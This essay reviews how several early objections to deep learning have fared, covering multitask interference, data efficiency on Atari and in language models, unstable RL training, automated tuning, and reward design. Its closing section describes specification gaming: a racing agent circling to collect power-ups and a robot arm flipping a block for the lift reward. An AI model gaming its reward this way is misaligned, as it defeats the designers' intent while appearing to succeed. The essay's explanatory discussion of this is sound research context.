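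For speech and text, the formula predicted that the crossing point needing the least compute would be at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. As predicted, a 30-billion-weight model then did better on the mixture than separate models of the same size did on speech and text. The forecast was impressive because it was made from much smaller models, but Aghajanyan and colleagues checked only this one pair at full scale. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a later study of 457 image-and-text models as another hint of a threshold, and cautions that several studies in this area changed the amount of data along with the mixture.

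A model of fixed size can still run out of capacity as it learns more tasks. *ATLAS* (2025) studies the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of each added language to make a model slightly worse at the others. It gives a formula for how much larger the model and its training data must be to compensate, so developers can now estimate this interference in advance.

### Hadsell's test in 2026

Qwen3.5-Omni, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in spring 2026, is a reasonable candidate for the three-part test. It takes text, images, sound and video as input.

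The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that gains in one medium often bring losses in another, but it found that Qwen3-Omni matched models of the same size that handled only text or only text and images. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) again found no loss on text or images when it compared Qwen3.5-Omni with Qwen's own models of equal size. These are the developer's comparisons, but they directly address whether learning several tasks in one network causes interference.

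The model very probably passes the test of listening to music. Its training included more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, and it can take in over ten hours of sound at once. But the headline results concern speech and audio in general, and Hadsell did not say what a system should be able to do with the music.

There is no good evidence that Qwen3.5-Omni passes the *Space Invaders* test. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists searching the web and writing code from filmed instructions among the model's abilities, but not playing a video game from the screen. Speed would be one obstacle. The developer estimates that the model needs between a quarter and two-fifths of a second to begin a text reply to video, whereas the Atari networks of 2015 chose a move 15 times a second. A researcher could pause the game between moves, but that would make the game easier.

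None of the networks discussed here has documented results on images, games and sound together. Gato handled images and games but not sound. MultiModel, a 2017 network that Reed and colleagues describe, learned eight speech, image and text tasks together within about a year of the talk, but no games. Hadsell's claim was also about methods, and on that point it looks out of date. Gato's method accepts anything that researchers can turn into a sequence, and they have done this with sound in the mixed speech-and-text models. A demonstration of all three is probably missing more for lack of commercial interest than because of a technical barrier.

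### Interference when RL covers many subjects

Most of this progress came from learning by imitation or prediction, whereas Hadsell's complaint was about reinforcement learning. Recent findings conflict on whether subjects interfere with each other when developers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune one language model on several of them.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference. It trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights for 400 steps on each of five subjects separately, and for 1,000 steps on all five together, so the joint model had roughly half as much practice in each. The scores are percentages:

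| Test | RL on that subject alone | RL on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 60.7 |

*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for a Qwen model of the same size. Joint training did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse in programming. One difference is that the training mixture included open-ended chat, which the five subjects above did not. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also measured conflicting gradients between chat and mathematics. Including chat may well explain why joint training did worse, but none of these experiments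 isolates its effect.

Gradient conflict is also an incomplete explanation. In 9 of 16 test runs by Lin and colleagues, the gradients of two subjects pointed broadly the same way, yet the next update on one subject could still considerably damage performance on the other. They attribute this to successive steps that undo each other, as when one makes a word less likely and the next makes it more likely again. Their measure of this reversal correlated with later damage at 0.40, though the uncertainty runs from 0.05 to 0.69.

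When one model learns several tasks, the size of any loss in performance matters more in practice than its cause. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering from a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, then measured how much of the specialists' improvement a single model could keep. Reinforcement learning (RL) on all three subjects together kept 88 per cent, and RL on one subject after another kept 78. Distillation in which the student model writes its own answers and the relevant specialist grades every word kept the most, at 94 per cent. On a test of repairing real software, the starting model solved 36 per cent of problems, the specialist 51, the jointly trained model 49 and the distilled model 50.

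This method, now common practice, is similar to what Hadsell's group did in 2015, when the student learned from its teachers' play instead of its own. Ma and colleagues used the method on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) two. Developers train specialists separately partly to avoid interference, but also because separate teams can work in parallel and a failed run affects only one specialist.

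### How the objection scores

Hadsell's observation was mostly accurate. Nobody had a network that could do all three things in her test, and reinforcement learning on ten games at once barely worked. In her broader remark about multiple games, she overlooked the distilled network her own group had built. She made no forecast about this or about forgetting.

Hadsell claimed that general AI needs something that can learn multiple tasks, and that requirement is hard to dispute. But interference between tasks was soon overcome as an obstacle. The Verge went further than Hadsell and called a system that could write a poem, solve differential equations and design a chair "something else altogether". Ordinary language models can now do at least the first two with one set of weights.

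The difficulty is *solved* for Atari games learned together, since PopArt passed the median human score on 57 of them in 2018. It is *reduced* for general models. Interference between tasks is weaker in larger networks, and training on a mixture sometimes improves their results, but joint RL can still produce gains around a tenth smaller than those of specialists, so developers train specialists first.

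## Learning needs far more data than people do

Large mixed training sets dealt with much of what troubled Hadsell, but they made the problem Neil Lawrence had raised, deep learning's need for data, look worse. *These are three of the biggest problems facing today’s AI* reported his estimate that deep learning needs "hundreds of thousands times more" data than a person. He pointed out that deep learning had succeeded with speech and images because such data is easy to acquire. Medical data is harder to get, since it is "generally considered unethical to force people to become sick" to produce more of it.

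The article's figure of "another 60 years" for a remedy is the gap between Newcomen's engine and Watt's. The figure deserves little weight as a forecast because it is not based on any estimate of how hard the research would be.

Gary Marcus illustrated the same complaint with an invented word. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, you can immediately tell whether you have one and whether your best friend does. Marcus argued that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition like this, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

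Alex Irpan had the firmest numbers, and they concern Atari games again.

### From 83 hours of play to two

Irpan took his figures from Rainbow, a 2017 DeepMind system that combined several improvements to the 2015 Atari system. Rainbow trained a separate network on each of 57 games, and its median score reached human level after about 18 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up within minutes. The figure excludes failed runs and tuning time.

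The size of the gap depends on which human the network is compared with. Rainbow needed a thousand times as many frames as a person sees in five minutes of play, which is 18,000. But the scores that count as human level came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, and Rainbow needed only about 40 times as much play as the tester. Both ratios are far below Lawrence's.

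Irpan considered the reply that the need for data doesn't matter where experience is easy to generate. He accepted this for games but thought most real-world settings were different. Even simulated robots that received the exact position of every joint, and so did not have to learn to see, needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn.

In 2019 Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced a much stricter test, *Atari 100k*, in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. It allows a system 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames, so a system gets 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, per game. That is close to the practice time the human tester had.

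Two years later, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that a system called EfficientZero had reached human level within this limit. EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts the result of each possible move. Before moving, it uses the model to try out many sequences of moves and picks a promising one. Points are rare in most games, so the score alone gives a network little to learn from. EfficientZero can also learn from every frame, by comparing the next state it predicted with the state it extracts from the real next screen.

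BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"; Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) does not use lookahead. Like older methods, it estimates how good each move is, but it uses a much larger network and trains it far more on stored play. BBF updates its weights eight times per move, compared with once every four moves for Rainbow. This much training on so little play would normally make the network rely too heavily on its earliest experience. To prevent this, BBF periodically resets part of the network towards random weights and lets it relearn from the stored play.

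| System | Frames per game | Hours of play | Median score (human = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Atari system, 2015 | 200 million | 926 | below 100 |
| Distributional DQN, 2017 | 70 million | 324 | 100 |
| Rainbow, 2017 | 18 million | 83 | 100 |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 0.4 million | 1.9 | about 110 |
| BBF, 2023 | 0.4 million | 1.9 | about 92 |

The need for experience therefore fell about 45-fold in four years, with no such drop in computation. Rainbow makes about 1.1 million updates in 83 hours of play, and BBF makes about 800,000 in two hours, with a bigger network. BBF mostly learns more from each frame by training on it more often.

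The table's comparison also favors the two later systems. The first three rows cover 57 games, but Atari 100k covers only 26, which its designers chose because existing methods could make some progress on them in the time allowed. That rules out games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In his notes for Keen Technologies, Carmack adds that the scores are noisy, that the games respond to moves with artificial regularity, and that many of the newer systems are too slow for real-time play or fail when their moves take effect after a short delay.

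### Three meanings of "data-hungry"

A person who picks up Pong in five minutes has already spent years learning to see, and knows that balls bounce and ladders are for climbing, whereas Rainbow starts from random weights. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much such prior knowledge matters in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They redrew a simple game so that its objects looked unfamiliar and the usual rules of thumb no longer applied. People who could finish the original in a minute or two needed around twenty minutes to finish the redrawn version.

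In his notes, Carmack makes a similar point in the network's favour. The usual 200 million frames amount to more than a month of continuous play, which is slow compared with a graduate student who learns the game in an hour, but looks better compared with a baby who masters a video game within a month of first opening its eyes.

The comparison with people had run together three different amounts of data:

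- what it takes to train a model from random weights
- what it takes to teach a trained model a new task
- what a company has to collect for each application.

In 2016, a new application usually meant training a new network, so the data used to train a network was often the same data that taught it a particular task. Pretraining separated the two. Since then, the amount of data used to train a network has grown, while the amount needed to teach it a new task has fallen.

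The separation became obvious with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared it with BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. BERT-Large had been fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples from these tests. GPT-3 beat its overall score through in-context learning with fewer than eight examples per task, or at most 64 in all, which is around two thousand times fewer.

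GPT-3 needed few examples of each task, but it used far more pretraining data than BERT. BERT's pretraining text contained about 3.3 billion words, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 72 on SuperGLUE, well behind the best fine-tuned system of the time, which scored 89. In-context learning gave fairly good results with little task data in 2020, but it became a good substitute for task-specific training in many applications only with later models.

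GPT-3 also came close to passing Marcus's test. Brown and colleagues gave it the definition of an invented word, such as "Gigamuru", and asked for a sentence using it. The prompt also included one to five other invented words, each with a definition and an example sentence. GPT-3's sentences were generally sensible. Marcus's test is harder, because it requires working out which of your relatives a word applies to. Current models can do this too, even with newly invented words, which are a better test than Marcus's own example because his has been on the internet since 2018 and may be in their training data. The learning lasts only while the definition is in the model's input, but in-context learning is still a mechanism for learning from definitions, which is what Marcus had asked for.

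Pretraining has shown more modest benefits in medicine. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, pretrained a network called RETFound on 1.6 million unlabelled images of the eye, then fine-tuned it to detect diseases. On two datasets of diabetic eye disease, it matched the best competing network with about half the labelled cases. In predicting heart failure from eye images, it did better than the competitors with a tenth of the labelled cases.

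These reductions in data are useful to a hospital, but they are far smaller than two-thousand-fold. A hospital also needs enough real cases to check that the system works, and pretraining does not supply those. The rare diseases Lawrence raised therefore remain a problem, although a smaller one than he described.

In-context learning is weakest on tasks that have little in common with the pretraining data. The best system on Continual Learning Bench closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score by learning from experience. Carmack asks whether a language model could carefully learn to perform well in an environment its training never included, and says this would be an important result even if the method were grotesquely inefficient.

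### The words a child hears

BabyLM is an annual contest in training language models on small amounts of text. Its organisers estimated that a child encounters 2 to 7 million words a year, a range they took from studies that recorded children's days at home. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how much text their leading models train on, but Alibaba does. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest figures that any developer has released. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so:

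36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

27 trillion ÷ 84 million ≈ 320,000

With the lower estimate for the child, the ratio is about 1.1 million. For GPT-3, it is about 2,700 with the higher estimate. Lawrence's "hundreds of thousands" was probably a loose figure and did not refer to language models, but it fits a large language model of 2025 well. By this measure, the gap between models and people grew more than a hundredfold in five years.

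The first of two good objections to taking this ratio at face value is that children do not learn only from words. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated that about 2 million bytes a second reach a child's brain through the eyes. Over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, this comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much raw data as 36 trillion tokens of text. But blind children learn to talk at nearly the usual age, so the stream of images cannot be the main reason why children need so few words.

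The other objection is stronger, because the child and the model do not learn the same things. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, along with computer code and a great deal of science. Much of that is factual knowledge, and no learner can know an obscure fact it has never encountered. Learning grammar takes far less text. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning models trained on no more than 100 million words. On the contest's tests of grammar and understanding, they outscored models trained on trillions of words, but they could not have written a program or explained a contract.

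### Getting more from limited text

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while the internet supplied more of it every year. That has begun to change, because computing power is growing faster than the stock of usable text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is within a factor of two of the higher estimate for a 12-year-old.

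Training a larger network repeatedly on the same text helps at first, but eventually the network memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Kim and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, prevents this. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. Together these steps matched the ordinary method with about a fifth of the data. A single network an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging.

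As with BBF, the saving comes from using more computation on each piece of data. It is also small compared with the gap between models and children. If a fivefold saving held at the scale of Qwen3, the ratio would fall from about 320,000 to about 60,000.

### What a falling loss shows

The most discussed recent evidence on training comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is what to track. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's own models to support this.

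Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute this loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average, over a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. If a model assigned the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. The loss would be 0 if the model assigned every correct token a probability of 1.

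Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not seen in training. Those scores mean that the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent.

Most of the fall in pretraining loss is recent. In a study for the evaluator METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

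It would be natural to conclude that OpenAI's models now learn more from each word, but the figures cannot establish this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's loss follows

loss = 0.6 + 0.3/√(*eD*)

where *D* is the amount of training data and *e* is how much the method gets out of each token. With both at 1, the loss is 0.90. Four times the data brings it to 0.75, and so does a method that is four times as efficient. Only the second is an answer to Lawrence. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and nothing in it separates the two. Raschka would like to see the same plot against the computation used in training, and a plot against the amount of data would be more useful still for this question.

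The sudden drop also has a more ordinary possible explanation. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. If so, part of the drop reflects bigger training runs. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes weaknesses in the measurement, since the held-out text is small and the figures may not allow for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

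Even a real gain in prediction per word would not directly reduce the data needed per skill, because loss and skill can change independently. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage. Loss also seems able to fall without a matching jump in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR found no break in two broad capability indexes to match the sudden fall in loss.

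The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any given skill. A model might lower its loss by getting slightly better at predicting brackets and variable names throughout a codebase, without learning to do anything new. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement a fall of 0.1 represents. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown minimum among the limitations that Pachocki himself acknowledges.

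### Scoring the data objection

Irpan and Lawrence were right that machine learning needed far more data than people do. Irpan's figure of 83 hours is documented, and Lawrence's ratio is rough but fits the training of today's large language models better than it fitted Rainbow. Both men compared an experienced human with a network that started from scratch, which made the gap in learning ability look larger than it was.

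Lawrence's forecast depended on an invention that would improve data efficiency as Watt's condenser improved the steam engine's fuel efficiency. If pretraining counts, that invention arrived within about four years of the talk. If it has to reduce the data needed to train a model from scratch, it exists for Atari games but not yet for language. OpenAI's own forecast is that fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, 49 years ahead of The Verge's schedule. The mechanism Marcus said was missing appeared in 2020.

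The objection was mostly about where the need for data would limit deep learning's usefulness. Lawrence expected deep learning to stay confined to areas with plentiful data, and Irpan expected RL to struggle wherever experience was hard to collect. Neither said that the need for data made general AI impossible. Language models now do useful work for companies that have collected almost no data of their own, so Lawrence's version has largely failed for tasks that involve text. It holds up better for rare diseases and for physical skills that few people have recorded. Some researchers also argue that models still generalise worse than people do, which would matter even if data were plentiful.

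The difficulty is *reduced* for Atari, where two hours of play now achieve roughly what once took 83 hours, though on an easier set of games. It has been *bypassed* for most new language tasks, because a trained model can often learn them from a few examples or a definition. It is still *standing* for training a language model from scratch, and developers have coped by finding more text.

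## Training is unstable and tuned by hand

Rainbow's 83 hours of play do not include failed runs or tuning time. Irpan considered these a serious fault of reinforcement learning in their own right.

Irpan's clearest example was Pendulum, the simplest task of its kind in a standard collection for testing RL. The system reads three numbers that describe a hinged rod and applies a twisting force to balance the rod upright. The reward rises steadily as the rod gets closer to vertical, which ought to make learning easy. Irpan ran the same program ten times with the same hyperparameters, and three runs failed. He wrote that a 30 per cent failure rate "counts as working" in RL.

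Those were the results after he had removed the bugs. He had expected to reproduce a known algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six, even with its first author on hand to answer questions. If an image classifier had done no better than chance in three runs out of ten, he would have been sure the code had a bug. With RL, he could not tell whether a failure came from a bug, a poor setting or bad luck.

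Irpan also quoted an online comment by Andrej Karpathy, who was at OpenAI when he wrote it. Karpathy wrote that supervised learning "wants to work", because even a flawed program usually learns something, but "RL must be forced to work". *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* gives an example from a similar project in the same period, which took eight months instead of three. Near the end of the project, settings that had seemed fine turned out to train a dot to move to the centre of a square in only one run out of three.

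### What people tune, and why RL is more sensitive

The learning rate is the most familiar setting, and even the one-weight network failed to learn when the rate was too high. People also choose the architecture, which includes the number of layers, their width and the function each unit applies.

The *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so it determines the network's initial weights and, in RL, the actions the system tries first. Unlike the other choices, it has no good value to look for. A reliable method should give much the same result with any seed.

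An RL system produces its own training data by acting, whereas in supervised learning the data are fixed. Irpan theorized that a system that happens to find good actions early has good examples to learn from, while an unlucky one becomes more and more confident that nothing it tries will help.

Luck can matter a great deal in training. Suppose, for illustration, that an untrained system earns a reward in 1 attempt out of 1,000, and its behaviour settles after 1,200 attempts. The chance that it never sees a reward is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent. If it began with enough skill to succeed once in 100 attempts, the chance would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. Pretrained language models often start with this sort of advantage, which is probably one reason RL has worked better for fine-tuning than for training from random weights.

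In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured how much these choices affected several standard RL algorithms on simulated robots. PPO, one of the most widely used, scored 2,790 on a hopping task when its network had layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Three published versions of another algorithm, TRPO, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on a running task with the same hyperparameters. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant could also determine whether a system learned at all.

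Henderson and colleagues then ran TRPO ten times on the running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, they would have appeared to come from two different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, so anyone who looked for a striking split could probably find one. But some researchers were already reporting only their best few runs, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every RL paper in Henderson's review had used five seeds or fewer.

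This also affects the Atari 100k results in the last section. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis in which several well-known improvements on that benchmark vanished or reversed once the analysts accounted for statistical uncertainty. The drop from 83 hours of play to two is too large to be due to chance, but a small difference between two systems on the benchmark may not be a real one.

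### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper that had stood the test of time. He told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He complained that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others didn't, and had no rigorous way to choose between architectures. François Chollet agreed, and *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) quotes him on the "cargo-cult practices" of researchers who rely on "folklore and magic spells".

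Yann LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. In his reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. His better argument was that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because they lacked theoretical guarantees, even though they often worked.

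The reply only partly answered the objection, because Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht mainly wanted better experiments, not more theory, as they explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They objected to "trying things until they work" and asked for simple, controlled tests of why a method worked. They also corrected one of their own examples of unstable training. A colleague had traced it to a software bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and caused divisions by zero. Irpan had also struggled to tell bugs from instability.

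Hand-tuning could also mislead researchers outside RL. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* cites a 2018 study of language models in which a design that had hardly changed since 1997 beat its supposedly better successors when properly tuned. Years of reported gains from new architectures had come from tuning instead.

### Automatic search

By the time of Rahimi's talk, researchers had begun to automate some of the trial and error. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs a design as a list of choices, layer by layer. A program builds that network, trains it to recognise small photographs and measures its accuracy on photographs held back from training. That accuracy is the reward, so RL makes the controller more likely to produce designs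 like the successful ones.

For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the pattern detectors, with four options for each. That makes 64 combinations per layer and about 10²⁷ possible designs for a 15-layer network, before counting the connections between layers. The controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at a time on 800 GPUs (the chips that train most neural networks). The best of these designs had an error rate of 3.65 per cent, close to the 3.46 per cent of the best human design.

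Zoph and Le still had to decide which options the controller could choose from and set its learning rate. After the search, they ran a smaller search over the winning network's learning rate and a few other settings. Irpan considered the result one of RL's real successes, and pointed out that the task suited RL unusually well because even a one-point rise in accuracy changed the reward.

The search took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), but 28 days according to another survey, *AutoML* (2019). A later method cut the search time to about ten hours on one GPU by letting the candidate networks share weights. Even so, nobody could afford to train thousands of full-size language models to find the best settings for one.

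### Settings that carry over

Tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one takes less compute than tuning the large one directly. With ordinary methods this often fails, because the best learning rate depends on the width of the network. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of inputs of about 1 each, and a training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum. With 256 inputs the sum rises by about 0.26, but with 8,192 it rises by about 8.2. A step that suits the narrow network can therefore make training unstable in the wide one. The wide network has 32 times as many inputs, so making each weight's step 32 times smaller gives the same change in both.

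*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to every layer, including the size of the initial weights. The resulting rules, called muP, keep the best learning rate nearly constant as the network grows. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the pretraining.

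muP also bears on the alchemy dispute. It came from a mathematical theory of very wide networks, so Rahimi could cite it as an example of understanding that saves work, while LeCun could point out that the theory arrived after the large networks did. It does not cover everything. Settings that prevent a network from memorising its data, such as weight decay, do not carry over in the same way.

Henderson and colleagues had called for "hyperparameter agnostic" RL algorithms, whose settings would carry over between tasks, and DreamerV3 is the best-known answer. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used one configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, and outperformed specialised methods. An earlier version of the *Nature* paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World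 Models* (2023), had already described the method.

DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. Much of its stability comes from keeping numbers of very different sizes within similar ranges. For example, it compresses large quantities with the function

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) × ln(|*x*| + 1)

which turns a value of 1 into 0.69 and a value of 1,000 into 6.9. A game that pays out thousands of points then no longer needs different settings from one that pays out single points. PopArt had dealt with a similar problem when one network learned many Atari games together. DreamerV3 also rescales its estimates of future reward, but only when they are large, because enlarging tiny rewards would mostly amplify noise.

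The 2015 Atari system had also used one set of hyperparameters, as Irpan acknowledged, but only for games of one kind. DreamerV3 uses one set for a much wider range of tasks, though its results vary. It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), it does so only occasionally. Researchers also don't always trust the default settings. *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of drone navigation, compared several settings for a similar system before finding that one configuration worked in all four of its test environments.

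### Agents that tune

In March 2026 Karpathy let an AI agent do the tuning, in a project called autoresearch. As *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes, the agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. It ran about 700 experiments in two days on code that Karpathy had already tuned well. Fortune (2026) reported that 20 of its changes, applied together to a somewhat larger model, made training 11 per cent faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, said that 37 experiments run overnight had improved one of his company's models by 19 per cent.

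These are individual reports without controls. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep some that were due to luck, and adlrocha writes in *Auto-research* that some of Karpathy's gains did not recur in the next session.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) properly compares models with people. The model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same separate coding agent carries them out in every run. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU. The eight tasks are secret, but a sample task that isn't part of the test asks for the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and allows changes to the learning rate and other settings. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same rules, without AI help in designing the experiments. The best expert attempt on each task set the standard.

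The main measure is

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, and the difference was mostly the expert's pay. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models have recently improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good result.

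The tasks are easier than much of a laboratory's work because each has a clear score that the agent can check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the way of calculating it on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models also took too little account of luck. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much identical runs differed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that difference. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, although Henderson and colleagues had warned nine years earlier against relying on so few seeds.

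### Less handwork, or different hands?

Some of this hand tuning is no longer needed. A developer who uses muP does not have to search for a new learning rate at each model size, and a DreamerV3 user can start on a new task without weeks of tuning. Agents take over the tuning more than they reduce it. Karpathy's agent ran far more experiments than a person would have had the patience for, and it kept whatever worked, which is much the same approach Rahimi had criticized.

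People still decide what the system should learn, how to measure success and which results from small models to trust at full size. The last decision is the hardest to hand over to an agent, because an agent can run hundreds of five-minute experiments but a laboratory cannot repeat a months-long pretraining run. TasteVal used one GPU per attempt, a tiny fraction of what a leading pretraining run needs. OpenAI reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, which suggests that large runs can still go wrong in ways that small ones do not reveal.

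### How the complaint fared

Irpan's observation was accurate. Henderson's paper, which Marcus also used, showed this instability, and so did Irpan's own Pendulum runs and the eight-month reproduction project.

Unlike Rahimi, he made a forecast, which was cautious and has held up well. He expected RL to become more reliable but gave no date more specific than "a few years". One route he listed was to use RL only for fine-tuning, as developers of language models now do.

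Neither man claimed that unstable training made general AI impossible, and Irpan gave a good reason to doubt that it did. If a finance company trains three trading programs and one of them earns more, he wrote, the company can just use that one. Likewise, a laboratory needs only one successful run to have a model it can release. Instability still makes research slower and more expensive, but that is a weaker objection.

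The need for hand-tuning is *reduced*, both for RL on new tasks and for large language models. Sensitivity to the random seed is closer to *standing*. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Small changes in method can also still ruin a run, as removing the low-rank limit did with the robot models.

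## Rewards must be written by hand and are easily gamed

Training can be stable and still produce the wrong behaviour, because RL strengthens whatever behaviour the reward function rewards. Irpan argued that the reward must therefore capture exactly what the designer wants. Atari games appealed to researchers partly because each already has a score. Most useful work has no such score; for example, nobody has a formula for how tidy a kitchen is.

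### Too rare to learn from, or too easy to exploit

A *sparse* reward is given only when the system reaches the goal. In a boat race, it might be 1 for finishing within a time limit and 0 otherwise. This is hard to cheat, but a system that starts with random moves may never finish, which leaves it nothing to learn from. A *shaped* reward gives partial credit along the way, which makes learning easier but may also reward behaviour that the designer never intended.

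Irpan's best-known example is a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016. The game gave points for passing checkpoints and for collecting power-ups that help a boat finish sooner. The system learned to collect power-ups over and over because that earned more points than finishing the race.

In another example, a robot arm had to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and in some runs the arm learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Turning a 5-centimetre-tall block upside down raises its bottom face by 5 centimetres, which earns the same reward as lifting it that far.

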